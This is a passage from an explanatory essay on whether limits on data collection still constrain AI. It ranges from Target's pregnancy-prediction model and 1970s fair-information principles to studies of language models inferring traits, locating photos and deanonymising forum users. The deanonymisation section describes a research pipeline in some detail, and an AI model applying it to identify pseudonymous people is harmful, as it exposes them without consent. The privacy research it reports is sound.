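# Does restricting data collection still constrain AI when models can infer the missing data?

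## What can be restricted: data, inferences and decisions

Data protection law, which Americans usually call privacy law, governs what organisations may do with information about people. It took shape in the 1970s, when governments and companies were moving their files onto computers. Two ideas from that decade are still central to it in much of the world: an organisation should gather no more information about a person than it needs, and it should not gather information for one purpose and then use it for another.

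Both ideas control what information gets into an organisation's files and where it may go from there. This made sense when an organisation could learn something about a person only from that person or from somebody who already had it on record. Given enough ordinary data, such as purchases, posts or locations, a statistical model can now estimate facts that no one handed over, and AI has made such estimates easier to produce and more varied. Critics of the existing law conclude that limits on collection are no longer effective, but whether that follows depends on the facts, models and limits involved.

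Personal data has a wide meaning in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 4 covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and an identification number or location data can make a person identifiable just as a name can. That definition looks fairly stable. In October 2026, as White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported, EU governments agreed to keep it in their position on a package of amendments to the bloc's digital laws, though they still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. An inference is a conclusion about a person that a model derives from other data and that the person did not supply. (Engineers also use "inference" for the running of any trained model, whatever it computes. The debate over privacy law uses the narrower sense.)

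### From a bottle of lotion to a coupon

The standard example comes from Target, the US discount retailer. In October 2010 Andrew Pole, who managed the company's predictive analytics projects, gave a keynote at a trade conference and described a project to predict which customers were pregnant. A shop can gain a lot by learning of a pregnancy early, because families preparing for a baby buy many things. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, reprints the recollections of Eric Siegel, who founded the conference and invited Pole. Siegel recalled looking around the room for a reaction and seeing none. The uproar came in February 2012, when Charles Duhigg wrote about the project in the New York Times Magazine.

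Suppose a Target customer buys a bottle of unscented lotion. The till records the sale, and Target stores it with the customer's earlier purchases under a Guest ID. According to VICE, Target also links this ID to the customer's age, marital status, part of town, estimated salary and credit cards, among other things. The purchase history reveals more than the lotion alone, which reveals almost nothing. The record then passes from sales to marketing, where analysts use many customers' histories to train a model to find which purchases tend to go with pregnancy. Pole's list had 25 products. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, Solove (2026) names unscented lotion, scent-free soap, cotton balls and vitamins, and says Target wanted to detect the pregnancy before the woman began buying baby products.

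Once the model is trained, Target can run it on a single customer's history to get a "pregnancy prediction" score and an estimated due date. These are inferences, because the woman's purchases showed Target that she bought lotion, and her file now contains an estimate about her pregnancy. The company then makes a decision, which is to mail her coupons for baby goods mixed with unrelated offers.

That much rests on Pole's talk and on reporting about it, but the best-known part of the story has much weaker support. In Duhigg's article, a man storms into a Target near Minneapolis to complain that his teenage daughter is getting coupons for baby clothes, and later learns that she is pregnant. Siegel points out that the man is anonymous and that nothing in the article ties those coupons to Pole's model. Piatetsky adds that Target deliberately mixed its baby offers with others, so the father should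 not have noticed them, and that the company may simply have put the girl in the wrong marketing segment. The point about mixed offers is not conclusive, since the booklet would still contain baby coupons, and Siegel is hardly neutral, since he organises conferences for the industry. Still, the article does not link the model to the girl, and Solove retells the episode in 2026 without mentioning this gap. The example holds without the episode, because a retailer set out to estimate a health fact from groceries and its own statistician described how.

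### Where a rule can step in

Legislators can intervene at any point along this path. An input-side control limits what data an organisation collects, keeps, shares or reuses. A model-side control limits what a system may infer or output. A use-side control limits what an organisation may decide or do with information, regardless of how it obtained that information. The first two can be technical measures as well as legal ones. For example, a till that never records the customer's number and a statute that forbids recording it are both input-side controls.

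| Stage | A rule that could apply to the lotion purchase | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Do not link a sale to a customer number unless the customer agrees | Input-side |
| Storage | Delete the purchase history after a fixed period | Input-side |
| Reuse | Use sales records for sales and refunds, and not for marketing | Input-side |
| Training | Do not train models on these records | Input-side |
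| Training | Do not build a model that predicts pregnancy | Model-side |
| Inference | Do not compute or output a pregnancy score | Model-side |
| Decision | Do not vary offers, prices or job prospects by pregnancy | Use-side |

A legislature could write these rules, but Target did not break them. The company is American, and the project is older than the GDPR.

Training appears twice in the table because restricting the data used to train a model and banning the model itself have different effects. If one shopper keeps her records out of the training set, Target loses one history among many and the model barely changes. The company can still score her if it can see what she buys. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, makes a similar observation about large AI models, which can use mundane data about other people to draw sensitive conclusions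 about any individual. Opting out of training therefore protects the shopper very little. She gets much more protection from refusing to let the till link her purchases to a Guest ID, because the model then has no purchase history to score.

### Two limits from the 1970s

Purpose limitation is the duty to collect data for a specified purpose and not to reuse it for an incompatible one. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, included an early version as the third of its five principles. Under that principle, people must have a way to stop information "obtained for one purpose" from being used for others without their consent. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation now requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes"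 and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes.

Data minimisation is the duty to collect and process only the personal data needed for a stated purpose, according to the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*. The five American principles do not include it, but Britain's Younger Committee had recommended in 1972 that organisations collect and hold "the minimum necessary" for the purpose they had specified. Article 5 of the GDPR contains the modern version.

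Lawyers call these rules the fair information practices. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, issued a revised set in 1980. *Fair Information Practices* (DON CIO, 2010), a history from the US Navy's information office, traces the privacy laws of the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the European Union to that version. Gellman's *Fair Information Practices* (2025) finds that international agreement on the core practices has held since the late 1970s.

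The early rules were written with files in mind. HEW's committee worried that the Social Security number would let someone assemble a dossier on a person from facts already recorded in scattered systems. Its third principle applies to information that an organisation obtained. Target obtained the record of the lotion purchase, so a strict purpose limit would at least raise a question about whether the marketing analysts could use it. Target calculated the pregnancy score itself, so a rule written for information that comes from outside fits the score less easily.

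Even so, the old lists did more than limit what to ask. The Younger Committee also wanted designers to specify how long a system should keep information and, in statistical systems, to provide for separating people's identities from the rest of the data. Either measure would have interfered with Pole's project. Deleting purchase histories every month would leave a model with less data to work with. Target could still use histories without identities to help train a model, but not to work out where to send the coupons. The committee urged the data-processing industry to adopt the safeguards voluntarily rather than asking for a law, and the British Computer Society took them up as a professional code.

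### The substitution claim

Substitution is the use of an inferred fact in place of one that an organisation did not collect, or could not lawfully collect. The substitution claim is that if an organisation can estimate a withheld fact well enough from data it is permitted to hold, a ban on collecting the fact no longer prevents the organisation from using it. In Target's case, *S* is the withheld fact (pregnancy), *X* is the permitted data (the purchase history) and *f*(*X*) is the model's estimate of *S*. A ban on collecting *S* does not restrict *X*, so Target can use *f*(*X*) for any decision it would have based on *S*. How much worse these decisions are depends on how often *f*(*X*) differs from *S* and how much each difference matters.

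Solove concludes from this that the consequences of AI inference "shatter the foundations of many privacy laws". The conditional is narrower, since it concerns only a ban on collecting *S*, and input-side controls can also restrict *X*. A law forbidding Target to ask customers whether they were pregnant would have removed none of the data Pole used, while a law against keeping purchases under a Guest ID would have removed nearly all of it. The lotion is a proxy, a permitted piece of data that carries information about a withheld one. Proxies are hard to restrict in practice because nobody can list them all in advance, and few legislators in 2010 would have thought to include cotton balls in a list of health data.

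The claim also runs together three questions that have different answers and call for different evidence.

Whether a withheld fact can be inferred at all is a statistical question. The permitted data, *X*, must carry some information about the fact, so that an estimate from *X* does better than the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. This test is easy to pass, because even a slight improvement on the base rate counts. Pregnancy can very probably be inferred from shopping data, although the public evidence for this goes back to Target's own statistician.

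The Target story has misled people about whether such inferences are accurate enough to act on. Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who spent years building similar systems for retailers and advertisers, told Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, that "there's a huge false positive issue" and that nobody hears about the women who got the coupons and were not pregnant. Duhigg had written that Target mixed in offers for things like wine glasses so that pregnant customers would not feel watched. Fung says the company did this because it knew that many of the recipients were not pregnant.

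A poor inference can still be profitable. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in fifty customers is pregnant, and that one in four of the customers a model flags is. Coupons sent to the flagged customers would reach pregnant women more than twelve times as often as a random mailing would, although three in four recipients would not be pregnant. For a coupon, that hardly matters. But if an employer used the same list to decide whom to interview, everyone it turned away would lose the chance because of a predicted pregnancy, and three in four of them would not be pregnant. How accurate an inference needs to be therefore depends on the decision. The organisation making the decision sets the threshold by how much mistakes harm it, while much of the harm may fall on someone else. So a low accuracy rate does not by itself refute the substitution claim, because an organisation can act on a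 weak inference whenever its mistakes do it little harm.

Inferences can also become less accurate over time. Harford describes Google Flu Trends, which used search queries, without medical records, to estimate the spread of influenza across the United States. It did this well for several winters, then overstated the spread of flu-like illness by almost a factor of two. One explanation is that alarming news in December 2012 led healthy people to search for information about flu. Google Flu Trends estimated a figure for a population rather than a fact about a person, but a score based on shopping habits could fail in the same way if those habits change for an unrelated reason.

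Statistics cannot settle whether the law covers an inference. The GDPR's definition of personal data does not require that the person supplied the information, and a pregnancy score filed under a customer number looks very much like information relating to an identifiable person. EU law also gives extra protection to health data, which includes pregnancy. Whether that protection extends to a guess based on purchases of soap and cotton balls is a separate legal question, and the answer may differ between statutes. Rules on how information is used mostly avoid this problem. A law that forbids employers to reject applicants for being pregnant applies whether the employer asked, overheard or bought a score, although someone still has to discover that the score played a part.

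## How a model works out a fact that nobody collected

*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, *Communications of the ACM*, 2014) describes how Target learned which purchases go with pregnancy. The company needed the histories of women it already knew to be pregnant, so it used those of a few customers who had signed up for its baby shower registry. Analysts worked out which shopping habits set these women apart and then searched for the same habits in other customers' records.

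To infer a trait that someone has not disclosed, a model learns how cues relate to that trait from people who disclosed both, then applies the learned relation to that person's cues. A legal or technical control can interfere with either the learned relation or the person's cues, and the effects are very different.

### One refusal among many disclosures

Since one shopper's absence barely changes Target's model, the few who disclose determine what the company can infer about everyone else. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". The minority can be very small, because how reliably analysts can estimate a relation depends mainly on how many people disclosed, and much less on their share of the population. A retailer would learn about as much from a few thousand registrants if it had fifty million customers as if it had a hundred thousand.

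It matters more whether the people who disclose resemble the people who do not. Barocas and Nissenbaum accept this, and say that an individual's refusal protects them less as the consenting group gets closer to a representative sample. Target's registry users may not be a representative sample. A woman who registers for a baby shower has presumably told her friends, and she may shop differently from a woman who is hiding a pregnancy. Target's rule could therefore have been least accurate for the customers with the most reason to object to it, although none of them could have relied on that.

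Other people can also supply the cues. Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, tested whether Twitter could have located people who had not yet joined. For each user in a sample, they looked only at friends who were already on the platform when that user signed up and had used its mobile app, which they treated as a sign that the friend had shared a phone's contact list. They used the most common city among those friends as their prediction. The median error was 68.7 km, against 6,309 km for a prediction from randomly chosen users, and it tended to shrink as more of a person's friends disclosed information. This took no machine learning, because friends tend to live near one another.

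Studies of other networks found similar results. *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (Garcia, 2017) used data from members of Friendster, a defunct network, to predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of people outside it. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) used members' email contacts to predict which non-members knew each other. These studies show that a company could build profiles of outsiders, but not that any company does. Everyone in the Twitter test eventually joined, and predictions may be less accurate for people who never join.

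In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) estimated how often an ideal algorithm could predict the next word a Twitter user would write. The limit was about 61% using only the posts of the user's contacts, and about 64% when the user's own posts were added, so the contacts alone gave 95% of the achievable accuracy. But the limit was still 51.2% when the researchers replaced the contacts with random users, because English is repetitive and people post about the same news. Real contacts added about ten of the possible thirteen points above that baseline, which is still three quarters. However, the study measured how well words can be predicted, which is a different task from predicting a personal fact such as someone's religion.

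In all of these studies, the researchers had to know who a person's contacts were. A rule against uploading address books would keep that information from a social network. Someone outside the network cannot get the same protection by refusing to share their own data, because their friends upload the address books.

### Why differential privacy does not stop inference

Differential privacy is a technique that adds random noise to a computation in order to hide whether any one person's record was used. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the formal definition. Let *M* be the computation, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra person's record. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair, taken in either order, and every set *A* of possible outputs,

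Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *A*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *A*].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, adding a person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. Someone who sees only the output therefore learns very little about whether that person took part.

Dwork illustrates the limit of this promise with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They rise whether or not her record was in the study, because the insurer needs only the finding and the fact that she smokes. Differential privacy protects Mary from harm that comes from taking part, and here there was none. Enough noise to protect her from the finding would have hidden the link between smoking and cancer, and the study would have been useless. (Mary also gains from it, since she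 joins a programme to stop smoking.)

Differential privacy guarantees that one person's absence barely changes the result, the same condition that made refusal so weak in Target's case. This guarantee is valuable against anyone trying to recover an individual's record from a model. But the technique "provides no bound on inferences" that rest on statistics about the population, according to *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022).

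That paper compares two ways of guessing a missing entry in somebody's record. In one, an attacker queries a model trained on the record. In the other, called imputation, the attacker estimates the entry from similar data without using the model. Imputation nearly always did better than attacks that could see only the model's outputs. Some researchers conclude that this sort of inference is ordinary science and not a privacy threat. According to the paper, that is true when the population statistics are already public, because releasing the model then adds no risk, but there is a risk when the model reveals those statistics. Target's purchase patterns look like the second case, since outsiders did not have the sales records to work them out.

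### Withholding cues from the model

Refusing to help train a model achieves little, but a person can still withhold the cues that the model needs to score her. Bayes' rule shows how much this helps. It multiplies the odds that a person has a trait by a factor for each cue. The factor is how many times more common the cue is among people with the trait than among people without it.

In an invented example, 2% of people have a trait, and each of five cues is three times as common among people who have it as among people who don't. The cues are independent within each group, meaning that having one cue makes none of the others more or less likely. Before the model sees any cues, the odds that a person has the trait are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Seeing all five cues multiplies the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which makes them 243 to 49, a probability of 243 / (243 + 49), or about 83%.

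| Cues the model can see | Odds | Probability of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 to 49 | 83.2% |
| 4 | 81 to 49 | 62.3% |
| 3 | 27 to 49 | 35.5% |
| 2 | 9 to 49 | 15.5% |
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2.0% |

Withholding one cue leaves the probability at 62%, so a company that acts on anything above 50% would still act, but withholding two would stop it. Withholding three lowers the probability to 15.5%, which is still nearly eight times the base rate and could easily justify sending a coupon.

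The table assumes that the model treats a withheld cue as unknown. If people with the trait are more likely to withhold the cue, its absence also becomes a cue. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) describes a method for protecting public records that lets a record's owner suppress an item only with a stated reason why readers will not treat its absence as a cue.

### Cues that duplicate one another

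Real cues overlap, which makes withholding them much less effective. Suppose the fifth cue is a purchase of prenatal vitamins, and the shop stores it both as a line on the receipt and as a "prenatal" flag in the customer's loyalty profile. The flag appears exactly when the purchase does, so it adds no information, and the probability is 83.2% whether the model has both records or only one. The probability falls to 62.3% only when both are deleted, which is why Al Ameen notes that a defence has to cover a redundant fact twice.

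Most overlaps are only partial. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues measured the effect of these overlaps on Facebook Likes, the pages users had publicly endorsed, in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2016). They used data from 164,883 Americans to build models of 23 characteristics, then counted how many Likes a user with a score in the top tenth would have to hide to drop out of that group. On average, users had to hide about seven Likes, from profiles that typically held more than 200.

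This is encouraging for anyone who wants to hide a trait, but a user who drops just below the top tenth may still score far above average. Users who really had the trait had to hide almost ten Likes on average, compared with fewer than six for users the model had flagged wrongly, presumably because a real trait shows in more of what a person does. Hiding the same number of Likes, fewer than ten, sharply lowered the predicted probability of being gay for one user but hardly changed it for another.

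A company can also make hiding harder by choosing a different model. When Chen and colleagues switched to naive Bayes, the average rose to about 50 Likes. Naive Bayes treats all cues as independent, so it counts overlapping cues twice. Given both the receipt line and the flag, it would multiply the odds by three for each and give 93.7% instead of 83.2%. Its predictions were slightly less accurate overall, but a company might accept that.

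The protection from hiding data also fades over time. In *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) examined a later snapshot of users who had hidden just enough individual Likes to avoid an inference. More than 80% of those the model would have targeted as Republicans could be targeted again, because they had kept liking similar things. Hiding whole groups of related Likes protected users for longer, but it also did more damage to predictions they might welcome, such as those behind personalised recommendations.

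Platforms that remove cues for everyone have the same difficulty. Goethals and colleagues, citing reporting by the non-profit news organisation The Markup, write that Facebook removed "Hispanic Culture" from the interests advertisers could target but at first kept "Spanish Language".

### What no model can add

The information in the collected data sets a firm limit on how far a model can make up for missing data. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, shows that computing on data cannot increase the information it contains about something else. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) write this as *I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*), where *t* is any function. Mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Y*), is the average amount by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, and it is zero when the two are unrelated.

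In Target's case, *S* was pregnancy and *X* the purchase history. Let *K* be whatever the model already knows from training. The model's output is then *f*(*X*, *K*), and

*I*(*f*(*X*, *K*); *S*) ≤ *I*(*X*, *K*; *S*).

A model cannot extract more information about a trait than its inputs and prior knowledge contain. This applies to every possible model *f*, including those nobody has built yet.

Cutting one redundant field barely changes the right-hand side of the inequality, so the model loses little. Cutting most of the correlated data lowers the right-hand side, and no advance in AI can raise it again. If a shop has no purchases to connect with a customer, and no other data about her, even the best possible model can only report the base rate. The limit depends on what data the organisation holds, so a company that deletes its sales records can restore *X* by buying similar data from a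 broker.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that today's models come close to the limit. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent, which mathematically contain the opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who cannot break the code. They therefore define a second quantity, usable information, which depends on the class of models doing the reading and can grow through computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts from the same objection, that the classical theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power. None of this contradicts the inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing only makes existing information more usable and creates no new information.

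Better models can infer more of the information in the available data, but they can't infer more than it contains. The photos on a phone have always contained a good deal about its owner, but until recently advertisers had no cheap way to read them in bulk. As models improve, people lose the privacy that depended on that difficulty, but they keep the privacy that comes from data never being collected or being deleted everywhere.

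Al Ameen tried to measure how much a record contains separately from how well a system reads it. Six systems, four of them language models, used the public records of sixteen invented companies to answer 128 questions about them. No system answered 56 of the questions correctly for any company. That figure was 61 before the last system was added, so the other systems had missed answers to five questions that the records did contain. The records may also contain answers to some of the remaining 56.

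In the same experiment, always giving the most common answer, without reading anything, was correct 479 times out of 1,842. For example, most companies are not about to be acquired, so guessing "no" is usually right. Restricting a company's record cannot prevent such a guess, because the guess does not use the record.

### From one trait to any trait

Target's model could estimate only pregnancy. To infer religion, the company would have needed another group of customers whose religion it knew. Researchers still build models of this kind, and *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that relatively simple ones can infer a limited set of sensitive traits from Reddit comments. A ban on collecting a trait partly constrains such models, because a company can't train one without examples of people who disclosed the trait. The company might still be able to get those examples, or a finished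 model, from someone else.

Language models largely remove that obstacle. They learn relations between words, places, habits and kinds of people from huge amounts of general text, so a user can ask about almost any trait without supplying new training data. Ogbogu describes a 2024 study in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a Reddit comment about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". The model placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers know the manoeuvre by that name. Nobody first had to collect comments by people from Melbourne. In the inequality, *K* is already very large when a company gets the model, so the company needs only *X* to make inferences.

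Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, tested this kind of inference on data from the phones of 465 volunteers. Their app sent calendar entries, contacts, the current location and ten photos to freely available Llama models, which the researchers had not adapted to the task. They prompted the models for sensitive conclusions, and the models produced them about health, religion, politics and money, among other subjects. Participants rated just under half of the conclusions as fully accurate. One model used a term in the organisation names attached to a user's contacts to infer that the user probably belonged to the Mormon church. Some of the output, such as an insurance policy number, was read directly from the data rather than inferred. About a quarter of the conclusions concerned "the user or someone close to them", so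 they could expose relatives and friends who had never installed the app.

According to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a language model could still infer demographic traits from chatbot conversations after the researchers had removed every name and explicit disclosure. The model relied on the style of the remaining text. Style is spread across a whole conversation, so an operator cannot delete it like a database field. To remove it, the operator would have to rewrite users' messages or stop keeping them.

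## What current models infer from ordinary data

The best-known early measurement used Facebook Likes. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel trained simple statistical models on the Likes of about 58,000 volunteers whose traits they knew from profiles and questionnaires. Given one gay man and one straight man, one model could tell which was which 88% of the time. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues tested language models, which need no such training set, on 520 real Reddit profiles hand-labelled with eight attributes. According to *SPARC* (2026), they found that the models could infer personal information without relying on memorised text.

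Newer systems outperform both. They infer traits from conversations even after researchers remove what users said about themselves, and they can often then name the user.

### Traits from chat histories

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* analyzed the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers also recorded each person's age, gender and country. A language model, Llama 3.3, removed every message in which it found an explicit statement about the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed the user's traits from the remaining messages. Using one model for both steps avoided the problem of a stronger model finding explicit statements that a weaker filter had missed.

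Recall is the share of true cases that a model finds, and precision is the share of its positive answers that are correct. The model placed 95% of the Indian users in India (recall), and 88% of the users it placed in India lived there (precision). The F1 score combines the two into a number between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high. The table gives the average F1 score for each trait, weighted by group size.

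| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Older machine-learning method | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model was far better than the older method at inferring country, where the Brazilians' Portuguese was a strong cue regardless of topic. It was barely better at inferring age. Results were also much worse than average for some groups, such as women and people over 45. But Llama 3.3 is an old, freely available model, and the researchers note that stronger commercial models might infer more.

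For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers ran the same kind of test on Google and YouTube histories. The model estimated age, education and voting preference best from chat histories, gender and income best from Google searches, and religion best from YouTube searches. Most of the differences in score between chats and searches were small, so a company that could not use one of these histories could get a similar profile from another. Some of the scores overstate how much the model inferred. Because 174 of the participants were men, answering "man" every time would have scored about 0.74 on gender, compared with the model's 0.90 from Google searches.

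*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred facts. The model was right more often about users' background, such as marital status (80.4%), than about their mental health (74.6%), although users disclosed background facts less often. With three guesses, its accuracy rose to 94.3%, but some questions had so few possible answers that three guesses covered most of them. The figures exclude facts that the model did not try to infer.

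How much of such a score comes from the data, and how much from luck? Al Ameen, whose experiments with invented companies date from September 2026, splits accuracy into parts:

Accuracy = *L* × *RA* + *G*.

*L*, the leakage rate, is the share of questions that the record answers. *RA* is the share of those questions that the system gets right, and *G* is the share of all questions that it gets right by luck. If a record answers 40 of 100 questions, and a system gets 30 of those right and guesses 20 of the other 60 correctly, its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2, or 50%.

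Guessing mattered even more in Al Ameen's second set of tests, on sixteen invented people, than in the tests on companies. When the language models that read the company records backed an answer with a quotation, they were correct only 49% to 73% of the time, compared with 93% for an analyser that Al Ameen built to derive each answer from the quoted text. The comparison favours the analyser, because Al Ameen developed it using the same companies.

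### Locations from photographs

A photo can show where somebody was even when the file contains no coordinates. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports results for two 2025 models on part of a photo collection called DoxBench. OpenAI's GPT-5 placed 20% of the photos within a kilometre of the true spot and 57% within 25 km. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 placed 23% within a kilometre and 50% within 25 km. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of photos out of 30, so the test probably used only about 30 photos. Newer models have replaced both systems and would probably score higher.

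The researchers then altered the photos in ways designed to mislead a location model. Almost none of the new guesses fell within a kilometre of the true location, but 58% to 83% still fell within 200 km, depending on the model and the alteration.

Landmarks can make photo-location tests too easy, since a model that recognises a famous tower may still be unable to find somebody's home. For *Not Where You Think* (2026), researchers therefore collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos and removed those that looked most like landmarks. The set includes 150 residential scenes. It covers six regions unevenly, with 199 photos from North America and 39 from Africa, so an average score would mostly reflect performance in the places with the most photos.

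### From a pseudonym to a name

Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to the person it concerns. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov did this with film ratings that Netflix had released without names for a prize competition, by matching them to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Their method compared tables of ratings, but forum posts are free text. Identifying a pseudonymous forum account therefore usually took an investigator, and few accounts were worth the effort.

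Lermen, Swanson and colleagues showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026) that language models can deanonymize people directly from their posts. They tested two systems separately.

The first system was an AI agent with web search. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own pages on LinkedIn, a professional network. They had a model summarise each user's posts and delete names, handles, personal links and other direct identifiers, then asked the agent who the person was. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It mostly declined to answer for the other users. Each profile cost between $1 and $4. The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users, identifying 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers. Many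 in the second group never mentioned a particular employer or project.

These users had all revealed their identities somewhere, so the researchers also tried the agent on people who had not. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, with some details redacted. The agent apparently identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and the researchers judged two other identifications wrong. They had no answer key, so they had to check each match by hand.

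The second system searched in the opposite direction, from a known LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account hidden among about 89,000 candidates. It worked in four steps:

1. Extract: a language model reads each person's posts and writes a short biographical profile.
2. Search: software turns every profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and keeps the 100 candidates closest to the target.
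3. Reason: a language model picks the likeliest of the 100 or rejects them all, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the stronger model gives a confidence score, and the system reports only matches above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer names and fewer mistakes.

With the threshold set for 99% precision, the system matched 45.1% of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right account. Without the reasoning step it matched 4.4%, and an adapted version of the Netflix method matched 0.1%. The gap between the first two figures is more informative, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed the Netflix method for ratings, and Lermen and colleagues had to fit it to a list of 332 attributes such as employers and programming languages.

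Searching a larger pool of candidates made the task only a little harder. At 90% precision, the system found 68.3% of targets among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. Extending that trend gives about 45% for a million candidates, though nobody has tested it at that size.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their test profiles are probably easier to identify than typical pseudonymous ones. Somebody who links to their LinkedIn page may care less about anonymity and so may have written more freely. The researchers expect lower recall in the real world but no more wrong guesses. Precision could still fall, because it is the share of guesses that are right. If the agent had made the same 25 mistakes but named only 68 of the 338 users correctly, its precision would have been 73%.

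Precision also depends on how many targets have an account to find. Let π be that share. Let *r* be the recall, *w* the share of findable people whom the system matches to the wrong account, and *f* the share of unfindable people whom it matches to any account at all. Then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + π*w* + (1 − π)*f*).

In an invented example where *r* is 40% and *w* and *f* are both 1%, precision is 98% if every target has an account, 80% if one in ten does, and 29% if one in a hundred does. To improve precision in the last case, an attacker would have to raise the threshold and accept fewer names.

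From a test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their system could find at least 9% of those who did while keeping 90% precision. By the formula, this requires a false-match rate *f* of at most about one in a million. The test included only about 5,000 users without a match, so it could show that the most confident answers contained no false matches in that group, but not that the rate was as low as one in a million.

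### How the amount of data changes the result

One of the Reddit tests shows most directly what limiting data would take away. The researchers collected posts from 9,781 people who had posted during 2024 both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They split each person's posts into two accounts, one for the main forum and one for the smaller forums, reduced each to a list of film reviews, and had the system match the two.

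| Films the person mentioned in both places | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The models and method were the same in every row. Recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% to 48.1% because the people in the last row had left more data to compare. The number of shared titles may not be the whole cause, since someone who discusses ten films in two places probably also writes more about each, but that is also a difference in the amount of data. The test excluded people who had not discussed any of the same films in both places, whom the system could hardly have matched.

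In another test, the researchers took the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users, on any subject, and split each into an earlier and a later part at least a year apart, with at least 100 comments in each. Choosing among 10,000 candidates, the system matched about a third of these users at 99% precision. In the film test, with almost as many candidates, it matched 2.8%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and scoring methods, but hundreds of comments evidently identify a person far better than a few film reviews.

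This is a practical example of the limit set by the data-processing inequality. Even a strong model could do little with a single shared film title, so a forum that deleted old posts, or kept outsiders from copying them in bulk, would protect many users against this kind of matching.

However, models can infer some traits from very little data. In the chat-log study, researchers showed the model the first 5% of each user's history, then the first 10%, and so on, and recorded the point from which its answer stayed correct. Among users for whom the model reached that point, the median was 5% of the history for both country and gender, the smallest amount tested, and 70% for age. Deleting most of a long chat history might therefore protect a user's age but leave their country and gender exposed.

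Which data is removed also matters. In *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 invented transcripts of medical consultations, chatbot conversations and meetings in Malaysian English. The transcripts contained no names or numbers, only indirect clues to details such as a person's job, age and home state. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the attacker, could re-identify 35% of the people. A person counted as re-identified if the recovered clues gave more than a one-in-five chance of picking out the right record. After a smaller model edited out the clues, the figure fell to 1% or 7%, depending on the instructions it was given, and most of the wording survived.

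Those transcripts were short, and the researchers had strengthened the clues in 61 of them by hand because the first versions gave away only 5% of the people. These clues may have been easier to find and remove than clues in real text. But Al Ameen found a similar result with company records. Replacing a fact with a true but vaguer statement hid it from four language models whenever it appeared in only one place, and took less editing than deleting it. The chat-log researchers, by contrast, had removed only what users said outright and left the indirect clues in thousands of other messages.

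### Names from a single text

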